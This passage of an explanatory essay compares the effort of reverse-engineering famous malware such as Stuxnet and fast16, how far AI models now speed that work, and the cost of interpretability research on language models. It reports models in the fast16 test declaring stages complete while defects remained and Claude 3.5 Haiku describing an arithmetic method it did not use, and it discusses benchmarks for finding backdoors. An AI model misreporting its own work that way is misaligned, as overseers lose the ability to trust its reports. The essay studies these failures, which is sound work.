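For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues looked for such habits by watching 16 experienced reverse engineers. Each participant reopened a program they had recently studied and repeated the work on a shared screen. The sessions averaged 70 minutes, while the original work had taken from several hours to weeks.

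Fifteen of the 16 began by listing the program's text strings and the outside functions it called. They used the lists to choose promising parts, then scanned those parts for familiar patterns. Once they had a specific guess, 13 of them tested it by running the program. Nine read some code line by line, usually because it was short or because the program was hard to run, but the interviewers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines that way.

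One participant, reading a short function in a card game, noticed that it counted from 0 to 51. Another variable was called "hold", a poker term. He decided that the function set up a deck of cards, stopped reading it and went back to the code that had called it. Other participants had rules for choosing where to look. One went to the largest functions first, and another avoided any function that the program used in 100 places, reasoning that the compiler had probably added it.

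The interviews are good evidence that experts skim and ask questions. But the participants already knew how their investigations had ended, so they may have left out dead ends, even though the interviewers asked for them. Votipka and colleagues thought the effect was small.

*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by giving 72 people two programs they had never seen. Participants had to work out what would make each program print a success message, without running it or using a decompiler. They read the code on a website that blurred everything except one basic block (a run of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle) at a time. This let the researchers record what each person looked at over 272 hours of work.

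The two programs together had 155 blocks, of which 94 mattered for the answer. The median expert never opened 24 blocks, while the median novice skipped only six. Experts also dismissed 22 per cent of the blocks after a single look, usually of less than two seconds, compared with 7 per cent for novices. Experts took 92 minutes on average to finish both programs, and novices took 340. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers defined the groups, because they classed everyone who took longer than 172 minutes as a novice.

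The experts in this experiment skipped some code, but not much. The median expert opened 131 blocks to understand 94. Earlier research had found that people reading source code often look over 70 per cent of it in the first 30 per cent of their time, but only 36 per cent of these experts did so, and the fastest ones moved through the code at a fairly steady pace. The programs came from only 146 and 207 lines of source code, so an overview may not have been worth the time. Mantovani and colleagues expected an overview to matter more in larger programs.

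They also compared the number of instructions in each block with the time people spent on it. For experts the correlation was about 0.3, so length accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in time. The researchers called it a "very poor predictor". Experts spent 19 per cent of their time on blocks that prepared a function call, probably because they had to work out which values the program was passing. The weak correlation applies only to individual blocks, though. A program with twice as many blocks could still take twice as long, because easy and hard blocks would average out.

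*Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to comparing whole programs. It describes a 24-hour contest with 23 small programs and more than 150 participants, who had to write source code that compiled into exactly the same machine code as the original. The organisers gave each program points for difficulty, based mainly on its size, so the points correlated strongly with the number of lines of machine code (0.83). The correlation between points and the average time to solve a program was weaker (0.54), which suggests that size matters but doesn't show how much. The average also leaves out people who gave up.

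Measuring programs in kilobytes is also a problem because two programs with the same logic can differ in size several times over, depending on the language and compiler. In the contest, each line of source code became 3.6 lines of machine code in the C programs and about 16 in the programs written in Swift, a newer language.

These figures allow a crude comparison with Stuxnet. The two programs in Mantovani and colleagues' experiment had 353 lines of source code. If each line became 3.6 machine instructions, and assuming four bytes per instruction, the experts got through about 5 kilobytes in 92 minutes. At that pace they would cover 27 kilobytes in an eight-hour day, almost as much as Stuxnet's analysts averaged in a month. Nobody could keep up that pace for long, and the exercises were much easier than Stuxnet. Even so, a difference of about 20 times is hard to attribute to reading speed.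 This fits Langner's account, in which his team spent much more time working out what the code referred to than making it readable.

The most recent experiment shows why hours may be a poor measure of difficulty. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, gave 24 experts and 24 novices two programs of 427 and 461 lines, with help from a language model on one of them. Participants worked on each program until they were satisfied that they understood it, then wrote an explanation, which the researchers marked out of eight. Experts spent 65 minutes on one program and 69 on the other, and scored 5.4 and 4.2. Novices spent 71 and 70 minutes, and scored 3.8 and 2.5. Because the experts understood more in almost the same time, the hours may reflect how long people are prepared to spend on an exercise more than how long it takes to understand the program.

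Together, the experiments suggest that analysts read selectively, although the evidence that they skim the program first is mixed. Nobody seems to have tested selective reading in a controlled experiment on a program as large as Stuxnet, where it should save the most work.

### What else sets the amount of work

The amount of work can depend more on how exact an answer people want than on the size of the program. One of the professionals Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed needed only strings such as file hashes and server addresses for a blocklist, while seven wanted to understand the attackers' techniques across several attacks. Another interviewee said he first ran a sample in a virtual machine. If that failed, he ran it on a physical machine in case the sample had detected the virtual one, and he disassembled it only if both runs failed.

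Defenders against Conficker could act once they understood a single routine, long before SRI had a full account of the peer-to-peer module. In Burk and colleagues' contest, the people who reproduced a program's behaviour before matching its machine code spent an average of 60 per cent of their time reproducing the behaviour. They spent the other 40 per cent matching details of the compiler's output that a malware analyst would rarely care about.

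Familiarity saves work for similar reasons. Analysts who recognise a variant of known malware can focus on what has changed, as SRI did when it described Conficker B++ in two days. Duqu, which came to light in September 2011 (Zawya, 2012), was built on the same platform as Stuxnet. Kaspersky later wrote that this had been evident to any competent researcher. But knowing Stuxnet didn't help with the 95 kilobytes of Duqu written in an unfamiliar style, and Kaspersky had to ask the public for help.

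The people who found Stuxnet had no such head start. In Kaspersky's *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011), Sergey Ulasen recalls that there was "no textbook approach" and that he and his colleagues learned as they went along. They already knew Windows, but Symantec's analysts also had to learn about industrial controllers. The summary of Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* gives a gas pipeline or a power plant as examples of the likely target. Symantec's analysts were delayed because they didn't know the equipment, and the delay would have been much the same if Stuxnet had been half the size.

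Obfuscation can make even a small piece of code take a lot of effort to analyze, as it did with that module. Flame was barely obfuscated, which probably helped its analysts get so far. But it was awkward to run because it consisted of several library files that Windows loaded at start-up, rather than an ordinary program. Some of Votipka and colleagues' participants read code line by line because the software they were studying was similarly hard to run. One was studying software from a cheap camera and decided that getting it to run on his computer would take too long.

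It is less clear how much the loss of names contributes. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), researchers used a machine-learning tool to add variable names and data types to decompiled code. Participants preferred the annotated code but weren't significantly faster or more accurate with it. In an earlier experiment cited by Votipka and colleagues, students and professionals both did better with a decompiler designed for readability. That decompiler also changed the structure of the code, which may be why it helped more.

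Effort may also grow faster than size, because the number of possible connections between a program's parts rises more quickly than the number of parts. Flame's 20 units could form 190 pairs. Most pairs presumably don't interact, but an analyst has to find out which ones do. The experienced engineers interviewed for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) had trouble keeping track of their hypotheses and organising their results, and a bigger program would presumably make both harder. We can't tell from the malware cases how serious this is, because nobody has published a complete account of a program as large as Flame.

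Of these factors, library code and how exact the answer had to be account for the largest differences among the recorded cases. Excluding library code lowers Flame's apparent rate from 1,000 kilobytes per analyst-month to 45. Size probably still matters when analysts want a full account of newly written code, but there are too few cases to tell whether doubling such code doubles the work.

### Which programs get studied, and for how long

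The programs in the table are not typical malware. Firms spent months on them because they were unusual, important or both, so a rate based on Stuxnet probably overstates the effort needed to read an ordinary program of the same size. The table also leaves out malware that nobody noticed. F-Secure counts Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame among the antivirus industry's failures because all three spread undetected for long periods, and similar programs may still be undetected.

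The figure for routine malware is unreliable for a different reason. Ten of the professionals interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues prioritized newer samples, and one said that malware often "dies" within hours, or days at most. An analyst with a queue of new files has to move on even without fully understanding the last one. Two days may therefore be all the time a firm will pay for, and fully explaining the same 12 kilobytes might take longer.

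Experiments have this problem too. In Mantovani and colleagues' study, 95 people responded to the invitation, but the averages cover only the 72 who completed both exercises. The others may have dropped out because they were busy, but if some were stuck, the averages understate the effort needed to understand the programs.

Work on the famous cases also ended when firms had less reason to continue. People had spent roughly 20 analyst-months on Flame when most of them stopped, and that figure is not an upper limit on the work a complete explanation would have taken.

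## How much of the work can AI now do?

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who co-wrote the 2019 report on the later version of Flame, tried for years to explain a sample of fast16, a sabotage program from 2005. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, eventually turned to AI models, and they published an explanation in April 2026. This is one of the few documented cases in which models helped with malware as unusual as Stuxnet.

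### Nine years from a name to an explanation

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools it had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool came with a list of drivers, programs that run as part of the operating system, usually to control hardware. NSA operators could check a computer against the list to see whether another government's malware was already there. Notes beside the names marked some as friendly and advised operators to pull back from others. According to SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), the note beside the driver fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS is the research group of SentinelOne, the security company where Guerrero-Saade works.

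That October, somebody uploaded a sample to VirusTotal. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by Kim Zetter, reports that nobody noticed it until Guerrero-Saade found it in 2019. According to SentinelLABS, the researchers were looking for the oldest advanced Windows malware with a built-in Lua interpreter, like Flame's, when they found svcmgmt.exe. A leftover folder path inside it contained the name fast16. The two accounts are compatible if Guerrero-Saade came across the sample during that search.

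The file is 315,392 bytes, a little under two-thirds the size of Stuxnet. It copies itself to other computers on the same network using weak or default administrator passwords. Before it spreads, it checks for 18 security products and stops if it finds one. It also carries a 44,580-byte driver, fast16.sys, which does the sabotage.

The driver sits between Windows and the disk. When Windows reads a program file, the driver can change the code on its way into memory without changing the file on the disk. It ignores nearly all programs and looks for .EXE files that have text beginning with "Intel" in a certain place, which suggests that their makers used Intel's compiler. It then searches the code for byte patterns, using 101 rules that also specify what to change. Most of the patterns involve ordinary instructions, but one block the driver inserts is a long calculation that rescales the numbers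 in three tables.

An analyst who has read all of this knows that fast16 falsifies calculations, but not which ones. Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk turned the driver's rules into search patterns and ran them on a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and those files all did precise calculations in engineering or physics. Their three candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program that models water. They suspected LS-DYNA most, because Iran had used it in explosives research, but they couldn't say what the altered numbers represented.

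Within days of the first report, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) examined the function that alters the simulations. About a month after the first report, Symantec explained what the alterations were for. The Symantec team included Eric Chien, one of the three analysts who had led the work on Stuxnet.

Zero Day reports that Symantec found two targets, LS-DYNA and a similar program called AUTODYN, and signs of a possible third that it could not identify. Fast16 acts only when an engineer simulates the detonation of high explosives with one of three mathematical models. Once the simulated uranium core reaches a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with about 19 for uranium under normal conditions, the malware replaces the real results with false ones in which the pressure is too low for a nuclear explosion. David Albright, the physicist who earlier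 estimated Stuxnet's damage, thinks that lowering the values by 1 to 5 per cent would have looked normal and still persuaded engineers that their design had failed.

The first report was right about LS-DYNA but missed AUTODYN, and SentinelLABS later ruled out the report's other two candidates. The report also placed fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, which is true only if counted from Stuxnet's discovery. Zetter points out that Stuxnet's makers registered domain names for its servers in November 2005, within about three months of when svcmgmt.exe was compiled. She treats fast16 and Stuxnet as parts of one campaign.

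### What the models contributed

It is hard to tell how much of the April explanation came from AI. In Zetter's account, Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk used AI to find out what the code was for, and the results surprised them. Their report doesn't mention AI, apart from a note that SentinelLABS added in July. That month SentinelLABS published a longer article on the subject, which Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reproduces. According to the article, the analysis originally took Kamluk three weeks of dedicated work, but with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as assistants, a less experienced analyst could do it in 8 to 10 hours.

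If Kamluk worked 40 hours a week, the models reduced the time by a factor of 12 to 15. But Kamluk had already solved the problem once, so whoever repeated the work could avoid his dead ends. The estimate also comes from the people who did the work, and it covers only one program. However, the person using the models was less skilled than Kamluk, so an expert using them might have saved even more time.

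Even without AI, three weeks for 315 kilobytes is about 450 kilobytes per analyst-month, or 16 times the rate for Stuxnet. This figure leaves out all of Symantec's work and the years of failed attempts, for which nobody has published any hours. Including them would lower the rate, perhaps by a lot.

Kamluk reported that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek Reasoner all failed to analyse the sample without help. At best, they classified fast16 as a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence from the operating system, and never revised that answer. Most human analysts also took it for a rootkit at first, because it intercepts file operations, as rootkits do. In this case, at least, asking several models did not guard against error, because they gave the same wrong answer.

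### Fast16 as a test

SentinelLABS then turned its investigation into a test for newer models. Each model received the sample, the disassembler IDA Pro and written instructions based on the team's working methods, but had no internet access. It had to give the variables and functions meaningful names, correct the data types, and extract and analyse the hidden components. The team judged this annotated code before looking at the model's conclusions. The team wanted every claim tied to a particular place in the program, because a model can write a plausible report about malware without understanding it.

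The test had eight stages. In the first, the model had only the sample and some templates. The team then supplied a copy of LS-DYNA, and later more versions of it, the two false candidates and parts of AUTODYN. In the sixth stage the model had to compare published claims about fast16 with its own evidence, and in the seventh it wrote a publishable report. In the last, it received new AUTODYN files and had to reconsider its conclusions.

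| Model | How far it got | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Stuck in stage 1, with some runs lasting a day or two | Never turned a lot of sound work into a complete result |
| GLM-5.2 (one run) | A decent attempt at stage 1 | Lost 113 functions and had to restore them from a backup |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Further than GPT-5.5, but not to the end | Declared work ready while it still had visible defects |
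| GPT-5.6 Sol (three runs) | All eight stages | Declared steps complete that later checks found faulty |

SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), an announcement for a webinar that September, reports that two of six model families finished. The July article describes only GPT-5.6 Sol finishing, and a second family may have finished later.

GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found that some of fast16's rules matched code in MOHID and PKPM as well as in LS-DYNA, but mistakenly suggested that fast16 might therefore be a general compatibility tool and not a weapon. It then checked whether the matches formed a meaningful series of changes. In LS-DYNA they did, but in the other two programs they were scattered fragments, often in compiler-generated code. The model marked the theory as rejected so that its later work would not rely on it. SentinelLABS had noticed the same matches early in its investigation and thought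 the model had found a better argument for dismissing them.

These results are impressive, but the test was easier than the original investigation because, from the second stage on, the team gave the models the software that fast16 might have been built to alter. Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk had to search for that software, and they found only part of it. People also intervened during the runs, set the standard of quality and pointed out things the models had overlooked. The models couldn't look up the April report, but some may have seen it, or articles about it, during training.

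The article gives neither the total cost of the experiments nor the time GPT-5.6 Sol took to finish. All the experiments together used more than 23 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words, that providers charge for when a model reads or writes them. The GLM-5.2 run used 267 million tokens on a budget of $100, and at that rate 23 billion would cost about $8,600. The actual cost was probably higher because GLM-5.2 was the cheap option, although about 94 per cent of the tokens were repeated text, which providers usually bill at a discount.

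### Rebuilding a backdoor

Another way to test whether a model has understood a program is to have it recreate the program. In November 2026, the security company Intezer published the results of trying this with the office messaging program Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and a sample of TinyTurla-NG. TinyTurla-NG is a backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access to a computer. Cisco's security researchers attribute it to Turla, a group known for spying.

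*AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes the procedure. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and made the engineering decisions, while another model, Kimi K3, filled three supporting roles. The agents had to produce readable, maintainable source code that compiled into a program with the same behaviour as the original. They could not copy in pieces of the original program or bundle other people's libraries.

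The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code for the backdoor. The compiled version had 296,960 bytes and 1,072 functions, compared with 291,840 bytes and 1,041 functions in the original. BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two binaries, matched 1,034 functions and rated the pair 92.8 per cent similar.

That percentage is a poor measure of whether the two programs do the same thing. Suppose a backdoor contacts its server every 30 minutes, and the copy does so every 30 seconds. The two programs could have the same functions, branches and calls, and differ in a single number. A copy of Stuxnet that required 3 frequency converters instead of 33 would have almost the same structure as the original but would attack the wrong factories. A faithful copy can also get a low score because the programmer split one long function into four. Intezer's researchers, who called the score "a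 statement about shape", made the same distinction.

The score may also overstate how well the agents did. About 3,100 lines for 1,072 functions is fewer than three lines per function, which is implausibly few. Most of the functions were probably standard code that the compiler adds to any program of this kind, and they would match whether or not the agents had understood the backdoor.

Intezer checked behaviour separately, with software that used Binary Ninja to translate both versions of each function from machine code into a more readable form, then compared the translations. This should catch a wrong number or a missing step, so it is better evidence than the similarity score. But it still compares only code, and Zorz's article doesn't mention a test in which both backdoors ran against the same server.

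The other two programs show how results vary with the target. Slack has more than 500,000 functions, mostly from libraries. Its server software is not available to download, so the agents built a replacement by watching network traffic and reading Slack's documentation. The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for Intezer to add a feature. The copy of Finder, a 25.8-megabyte program, still had gaps wherever it depended on other parts of Apple's system.

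A malware analyst would rather have 3,100 readable lines than a 290-kilobyte binary. But Intezer didn't publish how long any of this took or what it cost, so we can't say how much cheaper the agents were than a person.

### Programs the models had never seen

A model may do well on a program because the source code was in its training data. To prevent this, reverse-engineering experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs for a test called SRE-Bench. The programs average 16,900 lines (Zhang, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, 2026), over five times the length of the rebuilt backdoor's source code. They cover network protocols, firmware (the software built into devices), games, file formats and malware (Vals AI, *SRE Bench*, 2026).

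The makers then protected the programs with 44 techniques that hinder analysis. According to Vals AI, these cover more than ten types of protection, over half of which have no public version that a model could have studied. Combining programs and protections produced 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks, for a total of 1,572, and DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* describes six levels of difficulty. A fixed procedure marks the answers, so no judge has to decide whether an explanation is good enough.

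In August 2026, the best of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 61.4 per cent on average and completely solved 31.5 per cent of the binaries, or about 83 of the 262. Newer models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now. The average score was higher than the share of complete solutions because the model often worked out a good part of a program without getting all of it. That may be enough for a defender who needs a single routine, as with Conficker, but not for someone who wants to know whether a program contains one hidden function.

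Zhang also found that the models did about as well when a compiler had rearranged the code for speed or copied whole libraries into the program. Both make the work harder for human analysts. A model might therefore have saved Matrosov and Rodionov much of the work of recognising library code in Flame.

Hex-Rays' *LLMs have reshaped how we think about decompilation and collaboration* is more optimistic, reporting that in early experiments a single Codex agent could fully reverse most binaries found on a computer. Hex-Rays makes IDA Pro and has a commercial interest in the subject, but its claim is compatible with the SRE-Bench scores. Most binaries on an ordinary computer have no special protection, and many come from open-source projects whose code the models have probably seen. Zhang's experiments confirmed that the results depend on a program's size and on whether its source code is kept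 private.

Malware analysts rarely get such convenient material, because attackers keep their source code private and may also add protection. Intezer recommends encryption and obfuscation to software companies that want to keep AI agents from rebuilding their products, saying these "raise the bar". Malware authors can use the same methods. These cases don't show how much that would help them, because fast16 has only simple obfuscation. Its makers encrypted its Lua scripts and disguised some text, but the program had to decode both to run. No one seems to have published a test of current models on anything like Conficker's peer-to-peer module.

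### Someone has to check

Quesma's *Introducing BinaryAudit* tested whether AI models could find backdoors hidden in otherwise normal programs. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that had mistaken fast16 for a rootkit. It found relatively obvious backdoors in small and medium-sized binaries 49 per cent of the time. Most of the models frequently reported backdoors in programs that had none. If a model wrongly flagged one clean file in a hundred, a firm that scanned a million clean files would have 10,000 false reports to check.

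The models in the fast16 test were newer and made subtler mistakes, but they still presented unfinished work as finished. SentinelLABS concluded that senior analysts will not become redundant soon. It thinks weaker models can explain a function or draft a section of a report, while the best can continue an investigation for days under supervision.

How much harm a mistake does depends on how easily an analyst can check the answer. Intezer's exercise had an original to compare with, so software could check the answers. A model's description of what a function does is harder to check, but the analyst can at least go to the address and read the code. Checking a claim about a program's purpose may require evidence from outside the program, and finding it can take as long as it did before AI.

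Estimates of the time saved should account for the time experts spend checking the models' work. The figure of 8 to 10 hours for fast16 presumably includes some checking, because an analyst worked together with the models, but an unsupervised model's running time does not. If GPT-5.5 works for two days and an expert then needs a week to find its mistakes, the analysis has taken a week of expert time.

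### Which of the old costs have fallen?

Models have greatly reduced the effort needed to turn a binary into readable, annotated code. But for most of the famous cases, nobody recorded how much of the effort went into that step. Suppose it was half of the 18 analyst-months for Stuxnet, which is only a guess. If models did that half 12 times as fast, it would take about three weeks instead of nine months, but the whole job would still take almost ten analyst-months.

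AI models may also have made it easier to find published facts. A model trained on the list of Profibus device numbers, or on a manual that mentioned 9500h, might have recognised that number in Stuxnet immediately. Stuxnet is no longer a fair test of this, because explanations of the number have been online for 15 years.

AI models can't supply missing files. Symantec couldn't identify the third program that fast16 may have altered. When SentinelLABS designed its test, it still lacked a version of AUTODYN that it needed to check Symantec's claim. Researchers have found only one version of fast16, and Zetter notes that there may be earlier ones.

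A missing key is a similar problem. A model might produce better guesses for the two names that unlock the Gauss payload, but it could not test each guess any faster than existing software.

AI also hasn't settled who was behind fast16. Zetter thinks the United States, Israel or another ally probably made it, partly because of the reassuring note in the NSA's list. She writes that nuclear experts are certain Iran was the target, but Albright, whom she quotes, is slightly more careful. He infers that Iran was the target from the date, the focus on uranium and the access the makers must have had, but says he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Someone could settle who made fast16 with a document or a witness, as journalists largely did for Stuxnet.

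The reduction in analyst effort may matter most for files that nobody would otherwise have analysed. When SentinelLABS published its report, svcmgmt.exe had been on VirusTotal for more than eight years, and only one antivirus product there flagged it, with limited confidence. SentinelLABS suspects that other important malware remains unrecognised in similar collections. At 8 to 10 hours each, one analyst could analyse about 20 programs like fast16 in a month. The analyst would still have to choose those 20 from millions of files, and the models that Kamluk tried first would have labelled fast16 a rootkit without analysing it further.

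## What has it cost so far to read parts of a trained neural network?

Neural network researchers report their hours about as rarely as malware analysts do. The few published figures cover jobs as different as explaining how a network produces one particular output, labeling its parts in bulk, and looking for a flaw that somebody has hidden in it.

### Features and circuits

A language model takes in text as tokens and calculates how likely each possible next token is. It does this through a series of layers, which multiply and add numbers using the model's parameters. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the parameters stay the same.

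Neural networks are hard to read partly because many neurons, the units that each produce one activation, respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give a common explanation: a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature is a pattern that people can often tie to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". A circuit is a group of connected features or other components that together carry out one piece of the network's behaviour.

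*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". The researchers found that it worked out the state as a step towards the answer, rather than only recalling a memorised one. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that made the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features led to "Austin". The model also used a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

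The researchers tested this explanation by suppressing the Texas features and switching on the California ones while the model was running. The model then answered "Sacramento".

### Explaining one output

The method behind this example has five steps:

1. The researchers train a set of features to stand in for most of the model's neurons. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
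2. They run the model on one prompt, the text it has to continue, and record which features are active. With the largest set, this is about 235 per token.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections.
4. Software removes the features and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features in the graph to about a tenth and loses some 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain.
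5. A researcher labels the remaining features, groups similar ones and tests the explanation by suppressing some of them in the original model.

Most of the human effort goes into the last step. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits for one prompt takes a few hours, even if the prompt has only tens of words. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats an estimate from a podcast that an experienced person needs about two hours. The post was written by a newcomer to the method, who spent several days annotating the Dallas example by hand.

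Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this share hard to measure precisely. If failed attempts take two to three hours, as successful ones do, each satisfying explanation takes 8 to 12 hours in total. The figure may be lower, since researchers can presumably abandon some prompts early.

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the size of the answer while another computes its last digit, 5. Ameisen and colleagues went beyond this single prompt and examined these features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. This fits the explanation if the model kept the estimate of the size and added 9 to itself for the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, but the same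 reasoning predicts 92. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do, which was not the method it had used.

Even a successful explanation covers a small part of what the model does. In the terms used for malware, it gives researchers part of the mechanism behind one output. The method takes as given which earlier words the model uses at each point, so it can't explain why the model uses those words and not others.

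### Networks built to be readable

An alternative is to train a network that is easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing most of the parameters to be zero. In the most extreme models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. A zero parameter connects nothing, so each neuron has few connections for a researcher to trace.

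The team set 20 simple tasks and used software to strip the models down to the parts needed for each. It then chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took roughly one researcher-day per circuit. That time included removing unnecessary parts the software had left in and checking each description by experiment.

One circuit closes strings in Python code. A string is a piece of text between quotation marks, and the closing mark must match the opening one, single or double. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines which mark the model writes. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

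Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and makes the model write two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a long nested list would lower the average and cause a mistake, and the model did fail on such lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new failure from a circuit is stronger evidence of understanding than describing behaviour already seen.

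One of these circuits took a researcher-day, close to the 8 to 12 hours needed for a satisfying explanation of a Haiku prompt, but the resulting account was far more complete and the behaviour far simpler. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider it infeasible to explain the most capable models fully this way.

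*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. In an ordinary model, the same parameter can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. This makes the parameters harder to read than the instructions in a binary, where an instruction at a given address always performs the same operation.

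### Finding a circuit is now the cheap part

Researchers used to do nearly all of this work by hand. In 2022 a group studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) says that such analyses typically required substantial time and several researchers, but nobody seems to have published how many hours they took.

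Software can now find which parts of a network matter for a task. An early method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and checks whether the output changes. *MechRL* (2026) reports that a search of this kind runs the model several thousand to nearly 20,000 times for each behaviour. Other methods estimate the effect of many connections at once:

- *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 16 seconds per case on small test networks whose circuits were already known.
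- *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) extracted circuits for 2,000 prompts in about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or 43 seconds per prompt. Removing features one at a time took about 200 hours, or six minutes per prompt.

Computer time at this level costs little compared with an expert's time. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that ACDC only locates the components, and someone still has to work out what they do. A malware analyst is in a similar position after running a disassembler.

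*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated much of that remaining step for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its software groups features that play similar roles, and a language model writes a description of each group. Another model, given only the description, predicts which words activate the group, or which next words the group makes more likely. The better these predictions match the measurements, the higher the description scores, up to 1.

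On the Dallas example and similar prompts, human and machine descriptions of what activates a group scored almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. Machine descriptions of the group's effect on the output scored higher than human ones, at 0.81 against 0.65. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues still found human labels more reliable, so machine descriptions may have caught up. However, the software wrote several descriptions for each group and kept the one with the highest score, which gave the machine descriptions an advantage. A person also still had to choose the number of groups, and researchers already understood this circuit well.

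### Labelling features by the million

A set of 30 million features is too large for people to label, so researchers use language models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a typical procedure. Software collects passages in which a feature is active, and a language model reads them and writes a short description of what they have in common.

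The price of labelling features depends mainly on how much text the labelling model reads. If it reads 2,000 tokens per feature at 50 cents per million tokens, each label costs a tenth of a cent and 30 million labels cost $30,000. Both inputs are assumptions, but a large company could still afford the labelling if both were ten times too low. Checking all 30 million labels by hand, at one minute each, would take 500,000 hours.

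Machines can check feature labels, but they can miss labels that are too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well, although it is much too broad. Suppose a collection of texts contains "stop" 1,000 times, 50 of them in one of the two phrases. The label would correctly predict that the feature is active in those 50 cases, but it would wrongly predict the same for the other 950. A test that uses mostly passages where the feature is active will miss nearly all of these errors. Finding them requires scoring many more passages, which was extremely expensive with GPT-4, the model used at the time.

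Two years later, *DECODE* (2026) still describes machine-written explanations as prone to misdescribing the feature. It also discusses a problem that people can detect only by comparing features, because each label looks right when scored by itself. For example, a feature may seem to respond to the names of cities but stay inactive for Paris because another feature responds to it instead.

Some features are active too rarely to label easily. In a set of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, 15 per cent were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens made up of short passages. With longer passages, the share fell to 5 per cent. But a feature that responds only to a rare secret phrase could easily be among the inactive ones, and an investigator looking for a hidden flaw would most want to find that kind of feature.

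The features also leave out part of the network's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in a small 18-layer model with 10 million features. The modified model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was very confident. When they used the features to reconstruct the activations, the error was about 11.5 per cent for this model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku. These percentages show that a complete set of correct labels would still leave gaps, although they don't translate directly into a share of behaviour.

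Labels also don't show how the features work together. The researchers took a feature that makes the small model more likely to name a game and listed its strongest connections to other features. Many of those features had no obvious relation to games. With millions of features sharing channels, two features can appear strongly connected even if they are never active together. Filtering by which features were active at the same time helped, but also distorted the results. A labelled list of features is therefore less useful than a binary in which somebody has named all the functions, because a disassembler can show most of the calls between them.

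Training the features takes computer time as well. Ameisen and colleagues estimated 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. At an assumed $3 an hour, the larger job costs about $11,500. The team trains the features only once per model and can then study as many prompts as it likes.

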